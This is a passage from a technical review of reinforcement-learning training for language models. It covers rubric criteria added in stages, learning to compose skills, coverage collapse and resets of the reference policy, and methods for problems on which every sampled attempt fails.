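A training program could also add criteria in stages. If it first required three of the ten, a model that met each one 50 per cent of the time would succeed in one response out of eight, and 66 per cent of groups would contain a success. Once the model met each of the three 95 per cent of the time, the program could add a fourth that it met 50 per cent of the time, and the model would meet all four in 43 per cent of responses. Rewards would never be as rare as when all ten criteria apply from the start. A criterion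 that the model never met would still halt progress when it was added.

Sun and colleagues used a two-stage version of this idea. Their warm-up rewarded programs for passing individual tests, and later training rewarded them only for passing all the tests. This failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the fraction of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and no program passed them all.

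The problems can also get harder in stages. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small Qwen model to find an unknown number by undoing two to five arithmetic steps. The model then solved 38.9 per cent of problems with six to nine steps. Reinforcement learning on these longer problems raised this to 96.0 per cent, while further training on the short ones lowered it to 25.6 per cent.

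### Combining skills the model already has

In a chain of operations, the final answer is normally right only if every step is right, so a pass-or-fail reward for the answer is close to an all-or-nothing reward for the steps. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, built such chains from 25 functions that transform text, for example by removing vowels or sorting letters. They gave the functions meaningless names, such as func_16, and taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to apply each one from its name alone. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the correct final output, and tested it on functions left out of the reinforcement learning.

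After training on single functions, the model computed them correctly about 90 per cent of the time, but its accuracy on pairs stayed below 25 per cent. If a pair required only two independent steps, accuracy would have been 81 per cent, so the model did not reliably combine functions it could compute separately. In more than half of its responses to chains of three, it ignored the chain entirely.

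Training on pairs raised accuracy to 64 per cent on new pairs, from 5 to about 30 per cent on chains of three, and from 1 to 15 per cent on chains of four, although the training contained no chains longer than two. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers to the same pairs achieved only 15 per cent on pairs and at most 2.6 per cent on chains of three.

Before training, the model could already solve many of the pairs if given many attempts, so the reward had successes to reinforce. Correct answers to chains of three and four were rare, at 5 and 1 per cent, but a large enough sample would contain some. The best evidence of a new ability comes from chains of five, where the trained model's lead over the original grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yue and colleagues saw the opposite trend on public benchmarks.

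A similar effect appears in larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two maths problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. Compared with training on ordinary problems, training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40 to 69 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58 to 78 per cent for a 30-billion-parameter one. The models could already solve many of these chains without training on pairs, so the result provides little evidence about combinations that a model never produces.

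Training a model on skills separately is usually not enough to teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69 per cent on each of two maths skills after reinforcement learning, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks improves the single skills, but training on single skills doesn't reliably improve performance on the combined tasks.

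Sun and colleagues found an exception when they trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, with separate problems for features such as gravity and moving boxes. After training, the model solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems that combined two features, up from nearly zero. They suggest that code is easier to combine because a program can merge separate modules without a new line of reasoning. They didn't give the model large numbers of attempts at these combinations before training, so it may already have been able to solve some of them.

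Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe their result as in tension with Yuan and colleagues'. They took a model that could solve single arithmetic problems and used reinforcement learning to train it on chains of three to five. The model improved substantially if its earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, and not at all otherwise. The two results may be compatible, because Yuan and colleagues started reinforcement learning with pairs, which their model sometimes solved, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with longer chains, which a model with no experience of chaining may never have solved.

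In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly with Yuan and colleagues' text functions. They trained a small network on chains of one and two operations, then applied reinforcement learning to chains of five. The network never sampled a correct answer, so it never earned a reward.

They then had the model work through each chain one operation at a time, passing each output to the next step, and briefly fine-tuned it on the results. Only 77 per cent of these examples were correct, but the model then improved steadily during reinforcement learning, with half the token budget of the failed run. This warm-up helped less where direct training already worked. On programs that combine three Python functions, the model reached 55.6 per cent with the warm-up and half the token budget, compared with 54.3 per cent with direct training and the full budget.

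Composed examples can be this accurate because errors add up slowly over a short chain. If step $i$ is wrong with probability $\epsilon_i$, and the rule for combining steps is itself wrong with probability $\xi$, then

$$P(\text{wrong example}) \le \xi + \sum_i \epsilon_i$$

The bound holds whether or not the errors are independent. If the rule is perfect and each of five steps fails 5 per cent of the time, at most 25 per cent of the examples are wrong.

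Rewarding several criteria at once doesn't teach a model a component skill it lacks. Yuan and colleagues found that training on text chains also helped with Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, but only if the model had already learned Countdown's basic skills. A model with those skills solved 35 per cent of three-number problems after training on text chains, compared with about 17 per cent without it. A model without the skills failed completely. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 512 attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning produced solutions that the earlier model didn't find when fine-tuning had taught the component skills well. If fine-tuning had instead taught the combined answers directly, the earlier model matched the later one within 32 attempts.

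Knowing a component in isolation may not be enough either. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) removes a third of the component skills from reinforcement learning, along with every chain that uses them, and finds that the model doesn't recover them. Performance on longer chains improved much more when chains containing the missing skills were restored than when only the individual skills were. Shin and colleagues saw a similar gap when a model learned to join text-processing commands. It had practised each of the 119 command variants on its own, but 30 never appeared in its multi-command training. Accuracy on sequences of two to six commands was 88 per cent when every command had appeared in combinations, 73 per cent when one had not, and 46 per cent when none had.

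## How training can make the best response rarer

If a model already sometimes gives a response that meets every criterion, training has a success to reinforce, but it can still make that response rarer while the average reward goes up. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this coverage collapse and proves that it can happen even when the starting model gives the best response once in six attempts.

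They measure a policy's coverage by

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ is the set of responses that earn the highest possible reward on prompt $x$. If the policy gives such a response with probability 1/6, it needs six samples on average to produce one. The coverage number is this count averaged over prompts, so lower is better. A few bad prompts can dominate it. A model that succeeds half the time on 99 prompts and once in a million attempts on the hundredth has a coverage number of about 10,000.

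The proof uses a single prompt with a small set of possible responses. Training is supposed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum average reward, and $m$ is $1/\varepsilon$, rounded up.

| Response | Reward | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Near-best | $1-3\varepsilon$ | 1/3 |
| Each of $m$ worthless ones | 0 | $1/(2m)$ |

A policy that always gives the near-best response falls $3\varepsilon$ short of the maximum, so it misses the target. Training follows the exact gradient, so bad luck in sampling cannot explain what happens. Interference from other prompts cannot explain it either, because each response has its own adjustable logit.

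### One step of training

The exact gradient changes the logit of response $i$ by the learning rate $\alpha$ times

$$\pi(i)\,\big(r(i)-J\big)$$

where $J$ is the average reward. With $\varepsilon = 1/64$, the near-best response earns 0.953 and $J$ starts at 0.484. The best response's logit rises by $\tfrac16(1-0.484)$, or 0.086, times the learning rate. The near-best response's logit rises by $\tfrac13(0.953-0.484)$, or 0.156, times the learning rate. The best response beats the average by more, but the near-best one is twice as common, and the update scales with current probability.

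At a learning rate of 0.2, this step raises the probability of the best response from 16.67 to 16.74 per cent and that of the near-best one from 33.33 to 33.95 per cent. Both gains come from the worthless responses, but the best response is now less likely relative to the near-best one, so the next step favours the near-best one even more. As the worthless responses disappear, the near-best response keeps gaining probability, and soon the best response starts to lose it.

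When $\varepsilon$ is tiny, the two good responses earn almost the same reward and each worthless response is very rare. Small gradient steps then keep $p/(q-p)$ equal to two-thirds of $b/q$, where $p$, $q$ and $b$ are the probabilities of the best response, the near-best response and all the worthless responses combined. The last column gives the chance that a group of eight samples contains the best response.

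| Average reward | Worthless | Near-best | Best | Groups with the best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 77% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 61.9% | 13.1% | 68% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 83.8% | 6.2% | 40% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 98.3% | 0.66% | 5% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.07% | 0.5% |

If the best response earns even slightly more reward than the other one, its probability eventually stops falling and starts to rise. But the update that raises it is proportional to the probability itself, which is tiny by then.

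Huang and colleagues prove that before the policy settles within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, its coverage number must climb from 6 to more than $\tfrac17 e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}$. The average reward rises while the best response becomes rarer. Training needs at least $e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}/(630\,\alpha\sqrt\varepsilon)$ steps in total. At $\varepsilon = 1/64$ these bounds are too weak to show that the best response becomes rarer at all, but they grow quickly as the two rewards get closer. The table uses a learning rate of $\alpha = 0.2$, the largest that the theorem allows.

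| $\varepsilon$ | Near-best reward | Best response falls below | Steps needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/400 | 0.9925 | 1 in 21 | 24 |
| 1/1,600 | 0.9981 | 1 in 3,100 | 7,000 |
| 1/6,400 | 0.9995 | 1 in 69 million | 308 million |

Sampling from the untrained model would have taken far less compute. In 26 samples, it has a 99 per cent chance of giving the best response at least once, and a grader could pick that response out.

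### What this would mean for a rubric

Huang and colleagues don't discuss rubrics, so this example is only an illustration. Suppose the best response meets every criterion, the near-best response meets all but one, and the other responses meet none. At the start of training, about three-quarters of groups of eight contain a response that meets the last criterion. By the time the average reward reaches 0.99, 19 out of 20 groups contain no such response. The criterion has become unexplored, even though the average reward rose throughout training.

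Real rubrics are less extreme, because responses that miss several other criteria may still meet the one in question. The theorem also requires the missing criterion to be worth less than 5 per cent of the total, and its bounds become striking only for much smaller shares. But the best response can become rarer even when the gap is larger. Huang and colleagues plotted an example in which the near-best response had a reward of 0.8, as if it met four of five equally weighted criteria, and the best response had an initial probability of 1/16. The best response became rarer before it recovered, and training took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99.

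### Why a penalty for leaving the starting model fails

A KL penalty might seem to be the obvious protection, since the starting model has good coverage. The theorem covers this case too: the bounds above hold for any strength of penalty. (With no penalty at all they are much worse. At $\varepsilon = 1/400$, the best response falls below one in 10 billion.)

The policy can reach the target only if the penalty is weak. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, it must give the best response at least twice as often as the near-best one, although the starting policy gives the best response half as often. This requires $e^{3\varepsilon/\beta}$ to be at least 4, so $\beta$ can be at most about $2.2\varepsilon$.

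For $\varepsilon = 1/1600$, the limit is 0.00135. A policy that always gives the near-best response has a KL divergence of $\log 3$, or 1.1, from the starting model, so its penalty is only 0.0015, while its average reward has risen by about half a point. The divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so a response that the policy has almost stopped giving hardly affects it. When the best response's probability has fallen from 16.7 to 0.07 per cent, its term in the sum is only −0.004.

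### Resetting the reference

A strong penalty has the opposite problem. With $\beta = 1$ and the same $\varepsilon$, the ideal policy gives the best response 24.4 per cent of the time, up from 16.7, but its average reward is only 0.73. Any further increase in reward would be smaller than the increase in penalty.

The remedy that Huang and colleagues analyse is to make this improved policy the new reference, so that the penalty starts again from zero, and then repeat. If each round reaches its ideal policy exactly, the policy after $t$ rounds is

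$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,t\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model. Each round multiplies a response's probability by a factor that depends on its reward and not on how common it already is, so the best response gains in every round. In this example it overtakes the near-best one after 370 rounds, and the policy reaches the target after 740.

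The formula depends only on $t/\beta$, so a single round with the original reference and a penalty 740 times weaker would have the same ideal policy. Resets make it safer to reach that policy by gradient ascent, because the trained policy never has to move far from its current reference.

In practice, each round takes a limited number of gradient steps, which only approximate the ideal policy. Huang and colleagues prove that if every round comes close enough to the ideal, the average reward after $T$ rounds is within $\beta\log(2\,\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}})/T$ of the maximum, where $\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model's coverage number. For most prompts, every policy along the way also gives an optimal response at least half as often as the starting model did. With 1,000 rounds, this holds for at least 82 per cent of prompts.

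In the plotted example, resetting every 100 steps cut the time to reach 0.99 from 7,364 steps to 2,911, and resetting every 10 steps cut it to 520. Huang and colleagues also prove that simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with resets need a number of samples and steps that grows only polynomially with $\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}$ and $1/\varepsilon$. They prove the same for a method that resets the reference implicitly, based on the one Moonshot used to train its Kimi models.

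The collapse theorem concerns one constructed prompt and a policy that is a table of logits, so it proves that collapse is possible but doesn't show how common it is. It also covers only REINFORCE. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which wouldn't change the direction of an exact, unpenalised update on a single prompt but would enlarge the updates once all the rewards were nearly equal, so recovery could be faster. The full guarantees for resets assume softmax-linear policies, which amounts to training only the last layer of a network, and a reward that is linear in the same features. They also treat each response as a single choice instead of a sequence of tokens.

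### Shrinking coverage in trained models

Researchers can't measure the best response's exact probability in real models, so they compare success rates over many attempts. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen models and one Llama model with GRPO on about 40,000 maths problems and tested them on four benchmarks. Accuracy with one attempt rose in all 12 comparisons. With many attempts per problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than the original in 10 of the 12. For the smaller Qwen model, average pass@256 fell below its starting level after about 300 training steps and kept falling.

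The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B as percentages. The last column is for SELF, the alternative that Nguyen and colleagues propose.

| Test | One attempt: original | One attempt: GRPO | Many attempts: original | Many attempts: GRPO | Many attempts: SELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.9 | 28.0 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 89.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.0 | 14.1 | 67.6 | 58.6 | 72.0 |
| MATH500 | 59.7 | 80.4 | 96.0 | 92.8 | 97.8 |
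| Minerva | 11.6 | 29.4 | 66.9 | 60.7 | 71.7 |

To find the cause, Nguyen and colleagues saved four of the original model's responses to each training prompt and tracked their probabilities. As training went on, updates on some problems increasingly lowered the probability of correct responses to others. To a first approximation, an update on response $y$ to prompt $x$ changes the log-probability of response $y'$ to prompt $x'$ by the learning rate times

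$$A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\!\top}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')$$

where $A$ is the advantage. This interference comes from parameters that the prompts share, which Huang and colleagues' example deliberately excludes. The experiment therefore shows that coverage shrinks, but it doesn't test their explanation.

One of its findings does resemble the constructed example. Qwen2.5-Math can solve a problem by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. Reasoning in language was more accurate on the training problems, but code was more accurate on Minerva, a set of science and maths questions. During training the model gradually stopped using code, even on Minerva, and its coverage there fell.

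The usual safeguards didn't prevent these losses. Clipping limited probability changes for the responses in each batch, but violations of the same limits grew steadily among the saved responses. The KL penalty had the weakness described above. SELF replaces it with the reverse comparison, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which averages over the original model's responses and so penalises large drops in their probability. In the constructed example, the best response's fall from 16.7 to 0.07 per cent would contribute 0.92 to this divergence, compared with −0.004 to the usual one.

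SELF also trains only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong. With many attempts per problem, it beat GRPO in all 12 comparisons and the original model in 9. With one attempt, its accuracy was either higher than GRPO's or within about two points of it. Since SELF changes both the penalty and the choice of problems, these results don't separate the two effects.

Sampling can also cause a model to lose rare successes. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) models a prompt with one common wrong approach and one rare correct one, and shows that training on finite samples can make the model commit to the wrong approach before it ever samples the correct one. The losses should then fall mainly on prompts that the original model solves only occasionally, because it samples correct responses to easy prompts often and has no successes to lose on prompts it never solves.

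### Long training with resets

ProRL, an NVIDIA method, is the best-known attempt to run reinforcement learning for thousands of steps, and it periodically resets the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), an NVIDIA report on the same series of models, explains that the KL penalty increasingly dominated the objective as training progressed, and the policy almost stopped changing. At other times performance suddenly got worse, as when a model's score on programming problems dropped sharply. Resetting the reference restored progress.

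The NVIDIA team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight stages on maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. They reported gains of 14.7 per cent on maths and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain came from formatting, since the original model often put its answers in the wrong tags. The team measured average scores, not coverage over many attempts.

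It also doesn't isolate the effect of resets, because each reset cleared the optimiser's memory of past gradients, and the team often changed the training data, the reward or the number of samples at the same time. The penalty was very weak, with $\beta$ at 0.0001, whereas Huang and colleagues' guarantees depend on combining resets with a strong penalty.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on the NVIDIA report, measured coverage in the ProRL models in *The Invisible Leash*. They gave each model at least 1,024 attempts at each of 3,404 questions. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the original model never solved, but failed on 175 that the original had solved. Chance differences between samples would produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses, so they can't explain this gap.

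On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL raised accuracy with one attempt from 4 to 28 per cent. But with 1,024 attempts, the original model solved 40 per cent and ProRL 30 per cent. On three other kinds of puzzle, the first version of ProRL still beat the original model at the largest number of attempts tested.

Some of the lost successes may have been lucky guesses. With 8,192 attempts per problem on the 2024 AIME, the original model solved 93.3 per cent and the first version of ProRL 83.3 per cent, a difference of three problems. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would get nearly every problem right at least once in that many attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes this objection in general terms and recommends also counting how many problems a model solves with a given reliability. But 113 of the 175 questions that the second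 version lost were not maths problems.

Wu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on the same maths dataset, starting from the same model. With 256 attempts, the model solved fewer problems than before on four of six benchmarks after reinforcement learning, but on none after supervised training. On Minerva, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than the supervised one with one attempt (40.8 per cent against 36.0) but lower with 256 (55.2 against 66.9). Further training on this material therefore doesn't inevitably cause these losses.

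*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) gives a more hopeful account, in which coverage shrinks at first and expands later. It argues that once the most likely tokens have stabilised, updates can start to favour promising tokens that were initially rare. Huang and colleagues' example also recovers eventually, but this can take exponentially long. Continued training didn't help ProRL, whose maths scores levelled off after 3,000 steps and then declined. Liu and colleagues got the scores rising again with BroRL, which draws 512 samples per prompt instead of 16.

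*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) provides the cleanest test of resets. It compares them with a fixed reference whose penalty weakens on a schedule: $\beta$ is divided by 2 in the second stage, by 3 in the third and so on. The two methods have the same ideal policy at every stage. The weakening penalty achieved higher reward than a constant one, but resets achieved higher reward than either, so the advantage of resets can't come only from loosening the constraint. The comparison did not check whether the best responses had become rarer.

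## Hard problems on which every attempt fails

A pass-or-fail maths problem is like a rubric with a single criterion, so the model learns from it only when a group contains both right and wrong answers. When each response is correct with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses contains both with probability

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

Cai and colleagues prove that a group of responses is most likely to contain both successes and failures when the success rate $p$ is one half. For groups of eight, the chance is then 99 per cent, and it stays above 94 per cent for any success rate between 30 and 70 per cent. At a success rate of 5 per cent, it falls to 34 per cent. A long run of failures doesn't prove that a problem is out of reach. After 256 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). At that rate, about one in 11 groups of eight would contain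 a success.

Responses that all score zero can fail in different ways. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a model's eight attempts at a problem for which it could run code. In four, the model used up its 8,192 tokens without running any code, and the software cut off a fifth attempt after one failed run. In the other three, the model used all eight of its turns and settled on a flawed algorithm.

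*EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) logged 16,882 training steps on maths problems, with eight responses in each group. In 58.8 per cent of the steps, all the rewards in the group were equal. The share rose from 53.6 per cent early in training to 61.8 per cent late, probably because groups with only correct answers become more common as a model improves. Groups with only wrong answers are also common. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of a widely used set of about 17,000 maths problems even with 32 attempts at each, although the limit of 16,000 tokens cut some attempts short.

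*Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of GRPO at many points during training. The correlation between the share of problems on which every response failed and each version's test score, relative to the better of the two, was −0.86. A weaker model will naturally fail more problems completely, so the correlation doesn't show that these failures cause low scores.

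### Larger groups

Sampling more responses should help if successes are rare but not absent. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforce-Ada* that this is often true. A small Qwen maths model solved 26.5 per cent of a set of training problems with one attempt each, and 81.3 per cent with 256 attempts each. But generating 256 responses per problem takes 32 times as much computation as generating eight.

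Smaller increases in group size have had little effect. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, Beliaev (2026) doubled it from 8 to 16 responses per problem within a fixed computing budget, which halved the number of training steps. Accuracy on held-out maths problems rose from 30.1 to 31.7 per cent, which is within the margin of error.

In *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025) sampled eight more responses from the same prompt whenever the first eight all failed. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 34.8 to 36.5 per cent for a model with 4 billion parameters, but fell from 44.0 to 41.7 per cent for one with 8 billion.

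Accuracy rose to 39.6 and 49.0 per cent when the prompt for the extra responses listed the model's wrong answers and asked for shorter reasoning if earlier attempts had run out of space. The number of extra samples was the same, so the improvement must have come from drawing them from a different distribution. Without the hints, the model probably repeated many of its earlier mistakes.

### Discarding uninformative groups

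*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, samples 16 responses to each problem and discards every group in which all the answers are right or all are wrong, because such groups can't contribute to the update. It keeps sampling problems until it has 512 groups that each contain both right and wrong answers, then updates the model. Adding this rule raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 42 to 50 per cent, the largest gain from any technique in the recipe.

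Filtering helps because it replaces uninformative groups with informative ones, which makes the update less noisy. But if 58.8 per cent of groups were uninformative, as in Yu and colleagues' run, the program would have to sample 2.4 times as many groups to fill a batch. In *DAPO*, training nevertheless reached the same accuracy sooner with filtering. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found less benefit, with the model improving more without filtering after about step 75.

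The model learns nothing about the problems that filtering discards. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, which gave each method the same sampling budget, DAPO needed a fifth to a quarter less computation per step than GRPO. However, every response failed on a slightly larger share of problems with DAPO than with GRPO (34.5 per cent compared with 33.6 for a small model, and 24.9 compared with 24.4 for a larger one). When Beliaev removed the hardest problems before training, accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed (30.8 per cent, compared with 30.1).

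### Giving hard problems more samples

Another option is to move samples from easy problems to hard ones. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of two problems that share 16 responses, with 4 for the easier problem and 12 for the harder one. Suppose the model solves the easier one half the time and the harder one 5 per cent of the time. With eight responses each, the chance of getting both correct and incorrect responses, and so an informative group, is 99 per cent for the easier problem and 34 per cent for the harder one. With the uneven split, the chances are 88 and 46 per cent. The expected number of informative groups is about 1.33 in both cases, but more of them now come from the harder problem.

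Xiong and colleagues derive uneven allocation of samples from a change in the objective. If training maximises the average of $\log p$ instead of the average success rate $p$, the gradient for each problem gains a factor of $1/p$, so harder problems count for more. A program could multiply each problem's gradient by this factor, but when no sampled response succeeds, the estimated gradient is zero, so multiplying it has no effect. Raising the weight of an unexplored criterion fails for the same reason. The alternative is to draw more samples as $p$ falls, for example by sampling until a fixed number of responses have succeeded. With the same sampling budget, the method reached a given accuracy up to twice as fast as GRPO. But if the success rate is one in a thousand, even the first success takes a thousand samples on average.

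AERO, a method from Zhang and colleagues, has a budget of 16 responses per problem but starts by sampling only eight. If all eight fail, it samples two more at a time until one succeeds or the budget for the whole batch runs out. When fewer than half of a problem's responses are correct, AERO trains on the correct ones and an equal number of wrong ones.

For problems that remain unsolved, AERO replaces the observed success rate $c/n$ with $(c+1)/(n+2)$, where $c$ is the number of successes in $n$ responses. After eight failures the estimate is 10 per cent instead of zero, so every failure scores below the estimated average and gets a negative advantage. This produces an update, but it only makes the sampled failures less likely. The probability they lose may go to other common mistakes, as the earlier softmax example showed. Adding this step to ordinary GRPO raised accuracy only from 31.8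 to 32.2 per cent.

The table compares the methods on two Qwen maths models. Accuracy is the average over five benchmarks, and computation is in petaFLOPs (10<sup>15</sup> operations) per training step.

| | GRPO | DAPO | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model: all-fail problems | 33.6% | 34.5% | 26.1% |
| 1.5B model: accuracy | 34.0% | 34.1% | 34.5% |
| 1.5B model: computation | 3,627 | 2,722 | 1,811 |
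| 7B model: all-fail problems | 24.4% | 24.9% | 17.8% |
| 7B model: accuracy | 46.9% | 47.5% | 48.0% |
| 7B model: computation | 17,334 | 13,743 | 9,181 |

AERO roughly halves the computation, mainly because it updates the model on an average of 4.6 responses per problem instead of 16. It also leaves about a quarter fewer problems on which every attempt fails, but accuracy hardly changes. A model therefore seems to gain less than the correlation of −0.86 suggests when extra sampling produces a success on such a problem.

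*DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores the model's correct responses to each problem. If all current attempts at a problem fail, it trains the model to imitate the answer it would give if shown a stored solution. This could keep the model from losing solutions it once found, but there is no stored solution for a problem it has never solved.

### Rewarding variety

Other methods encourage the policy to vary its responses, in the hope of sampling something new. An entropy bonus adds a multiple of the policy's entropy to the training objective, which encourages the model to spread its probability over more tokens. A novelty bonus adds reward for responses that differ from earlier ones. In an all-fail group, this makes the rewards unequal, so the advantages are no longer all zero. But training then favours the most unusual failures, which may be no closer to the answer.

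Loosening the clipping limit serves a similar purpose. With the usual limit of 20 per cent, an update stops raising a token's probability once it has gone from 1 to 1.2 per cent, while a token with a probability of 90 per cent is effectively unlimited. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28 per cent so that the probabilities of rare tokens can rise a little faster. This slowed the fall in entropy and raised the AIME score from 36 to 38 per cent.

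Objectives based on pass@k reward a set of $k$ responses if at least one of them is correct. One way to divide the credit is to give each response the average reward of all the sets that contain it. The table shows these averages for a group of eight responses and sets of four.

| Correct responses in the group | Credit for a correct response | Credit for a wrong response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
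| 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Under an ordinary reward, a correct response always scores 1 more than a wrong one. Under the set-based reward, this difference nearly disappears once half the responses are correct, so training pushes the model less toward a single solution and puts relatively more weight on harder problems. If no response is correct, every set scores zero and the model still learns nothing.

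The exact gradient shows the same effect. The derivative of $1-(1-p)^k$ with respect to $p$ is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. With $k=8$, a problem with a 1 per cent success rate therefore gets about 120 times the weight of one with a 50 per cent rate. When every response in a group fails, however, there is no reward signal for this weight to scale.

*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the pass@k objective makes a model's outputs more varied and improves its single-attempt accuracy. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that the same objective can also lower single-attempt accuracy, because an update that helps a few heavily weighted hard prompts can harm many easier ones.

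An entropy bonus can also improve average scores. When Tang and colleagues added one to their method of listing wrong answers, accuracy rose from 39.6 to 46.0 per cent for the smaller model and from 49.0 to 49.6 for the larger one. These averages include many problems that the models already solved on some attempts, so training had successes to reinforce.

Qu and colleagues tested the same ideas on a set of only hard problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning eventually earned some reward on about 6 per cent of them. An entropy bonus combined with a KL penalty didn't make noticeably more problems solvable, and the model's entropy rose uncontrollably until its choices were close to random. Looser clipping also raised entropy without finding more solutions. Pass@k objectives did worse than the ordinary reward, especially with larger values of $k$.

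Entropy-based exploration did not help in two rubric-training experiments. In *Experience is the Best Teacher*, a search guided by entropy found fewer good answers than plain sampling. Zhou and colleagues' model scored 51.3 with an entropy bonus and 52.0 with plain rubric training. A missing criterion often requires a whole passage on a particular subject, such as the likely X-ray findings, and making every token less predictable is an inefficient way to produce one. Variety bonuses seem most useful for preserving rare successes during training, and much less useful for finding the first one.

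### Starting partway through a solution

If a correct solution already exists, the program can show the model its opening part, called a prefix, and ask the model to continue. A longer prefix leaves less work, so the model is more likely to reach the right answer and earn a reward.

Training the model to finish a partly completed solution can help it solve the whole problem later. Suppose a solution has two halves, and the model gets the first right 5 per cent of the time and the second, given a correct first half, 2 per cent of the time. It succeeds unaided once in a thousand attempts, and fewer than 1 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain a success. With the first half supplied, it succeeds 2 per cent of the time. If training raises this to 90 per cent, the unaided success rate becomes 4.5 per cent, and 31 per cent of groups contain a success. Ordinary reinforcement learning can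 then improve the first half too. The method fails if the model never reaches a usable halfway point by itself.

Qu and colleagues give the model a short, fixed prefix of a human-written solution and an instruction to build on it. They train on a mix of problems with and without prefixes. The model learns only from its own continuations, not by imitating the human text, which they found to be a poor training target.

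Beliaev adjusts the length of the prefix during training to keep the model's success rate near 50 per cent. The training set contains about 6,800 hard maths problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Before training, the program tests the model with prefixes covering 0 to 80 per cent of the solution and chooses a starting length at which about half of the attempts succeed. The model also attempts each problem four times so that the program can estimate its difficulty and lengthen or shorten its prefix by up to 15 percentage points.

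During training, the model writes eight continuations per problem. The reward depends on the final answer, and the update ignores the tokens in the prefix. Every ten steps, the program adjusts the base length $\rho$, the fraction of the solution that it reveals, using the two latest success rates $s$:

$$\rho_{t+1}=\rho_t+(0.5-s_t)\,\frac{\rho_t-\rho_{t-1}}{s_t-s_{t-1}}$$

The program draws a straight line through the two latest measurements of success rate against prefix length, and finds the length at which the line crosses 50 per cent. For example, if the model succeeded 70 per cent of the time when given the first 65 per cent of the solution, and then 62 per cent when given the first 60 per cent, the line reaches 50 per cent at a length of 52.5 per cent. The program changes the length by at most 5 points at a time, so the next prefix covers 55 per cent. In the last fifth of training,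 the program steadily lowers the maximum length to zero, so the model finishes by practising on complete problems.

The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B, with the same training computation for every method. All tests used the ordinary problem without a prefix.

| Method | Held-out hard problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.8% | 57.8% |
| GRPO | 30.1% | 63.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the solutions, then GRPO | 33.1% | 64.7% |
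| Fixed prefix lengths for each problem | 36.2% | 65.4% |
| One prefix length, shortened on a schedule | 36.8% | 67.4% |
| Adaptive prefix lengths | 48.2% | 70.1% |

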